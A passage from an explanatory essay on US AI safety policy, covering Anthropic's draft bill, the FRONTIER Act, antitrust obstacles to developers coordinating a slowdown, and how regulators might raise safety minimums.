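Hashim strongly criticizes the draft but says it has better provisions on company security and automated AI research than its main rival in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft, saying that it translated the company's existing proposals and left out some of what Anthropic ultimately wants. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering it even as a starting point was a bad sign. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic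 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised revisions.

Amodei's November essay goes further than the draft on several points. He writes that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for carelessness. Mowshowitz welcomes these passages. Amodei has not yet published these ideas as a bill, so it is unclear who would define an unacceptable risk.

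OpenAI has asked for national rules in more general terms. Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, and at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September he called for national and international standards. OpenAI also wants the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI that improves itself. A binding national law could cover Meta and xAI without their consent, but a call for standards leaves others to decide how strict the standards should be, who judges compliance and what the penalties are.

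American law also has limited reach abroad. It could stop Z.ai from selling a dangerous model in the United States, but not from publishing the weights in China. Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, better protection of model weights and action against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Those measures might slow a foreign developer down, but they would not require it to meet a minimum standard.

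### What Congress has done

Congress has not set a minimum standard. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. At the end of November, Stanton described federal legislation as largely stalled.

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July with Democratic support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Hashim adds that the bill, unlike Anthropic's draft, sets standards for evaluators. It would therefore do fairly well on the question of who decides. But the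 duties in Ripon Advance's summary are procedures, and a company could follow all of them with a model too dangerous to release.

The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI. An earlier draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A national law that replaces stronger state laws can lower the floor in those states while raising it elsewhere.

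Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's own proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

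### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

While Congress is deadlocked, developers could try to agree on limits among themselves, but competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts almost automatically treat agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal, and judge most other agreements by their effects on competition.

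An agreement to postpone new AI models resembles a limit on output. Suppose two companies with 10 million subscribers between them agree to wait six months, and the better model would have been worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber. The subscribers would lose $300 million. Successful plaintiffs in private antitrust suits can recover three times their losses, so the companies could owe $900 million.

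A safety motive might not protect AI developers from antitrust liability if they agree on a floor among themselves. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. A court could treat an AI agreement differently if it addressed a specific, tested hazard, but a company's lawyers could not count on that.

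In a September lawsuit, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. Several chief executives had said in the same week that development should slow down, but similar public statements are not enough by themselves to prove one.

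This gives a demonstrated standard one advantage over a pact. Anthropic decided on its six-week delay alone, and a rival that sees the delay and independently does the same has not made an agreement. A public promise to delay if others do is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted it.

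Most joint safety work is less dangerous than a joint delay. As a rough guide under general American principles:

| What rivals do together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share details of a new attack on their models | Low, if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
| Write a common safety test | Usually low, if the process is fair and each company decides how to respond |
| Refuse to deal with companies that lack a certificate | Substantial, because it may amount to a boycott |
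| Postpone or limit products | High |
| Ask Congress to impose a delay on everyone | Low, because the law protects joint lobbying |

Two kinds of exemption are under discussion. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would protect AI developers that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators also tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

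Critics say that developers don't need an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Altman himself said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

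These critics are convincing about shared threat information and common tests, which already carry little legal risk. They are less convincing about a joint delay, where the risk is high and a letter from the Justice Department would not stop subscribers from suing. But a broad exemption would let the companies choose how long to wait and what to call safety. A law that limited every developer would avoid the problem, since companies that obey a statute are not making a deal with each other. If Congress cannot pass one, a temporary exemption for a published agreement under government supervision would be harder to abuse than a broad one.

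### Rules that suit the companies proposing them

Cohere chief executive Aidan Gomez accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

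Established companies have used safety standards against competitors before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit. The association's code influenced building rules across the country, so the vote hurt a competitor's sales. The Supreme Court held that the legal protection for lobbying did not exempt the steel companies from an antitrust suit. The founders of a body like SAFA would face similar temptations, because they compete with the developers it may certify.

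Even a fair rule can favour large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and half of revenue for one earning $40 million.

Amodei's principles only partly fit the accusation. Anthropic already publishes risk assessments, has embedded evaluators, and has begun its own 14-day waiting period, so requiring these measures would burden its rivals more. But letting the government block models and limiting the pace of AI would restrict the leading companies most. The November principles are therefore harder to dismiss as self-serving than the October draft, which would have made it difficult to block a model. Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere scored lowest of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded.

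Legislators can answer much of the objection by scaling the duties. The FRONTIER Act would scale them by the developer's size, which spares start-ups but could also spare a small company with a dangerous model. Scaling by capability is more precise. Any company whose model can help someone make a weapon would face the full requirements, whatever its revenue, while other companies would have little to do beyond a basic test. The government could pay for the tests with a levy in proportion to revenue, so that a small developer would not have to cut safety to stay solvent.

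### How good practice can raise the minimum

A fixed minimum can become outdated quickly. Anthropic's October draft did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the minimum. A regulator with the power to update it could use the best developers' results as evidence, while basing the strictness of the rule on the risk.

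Take a safety test on which the best developer's model fails 1% of the time:

| Highest failure rate the risk allows | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|
| 5% | Require 5% and leave further improvement to competition |
| 1% | Require 1%, with a deadline for the others to catch up |
| 0.1% | Hold back models with the dangerous ability until a developer reaches 0.1% |

A floor differs most from a comparison in the last row, where every developer fails, including the leader. Governments will be reluctant to hold back a whole class of models, and may settle for 5% because companies insist that nothing better is practical. A developer that reaches 1% at low cost undermines that argument.

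Before a regulator turns the leader's reported result into a legal minimum, an independent tester should confirm the result and the safeguard's drawbacks, and check that another developer could reach the same level. The regulator could then publish the new minimum with a deadline of perhaps six months. During that time the leader could advertise its advantage, which gives it a reason to publish the result. Its rivals would know that they all had to pay for the improvement. The minimum would stay in place even if the leader's own safeguards later got worse.
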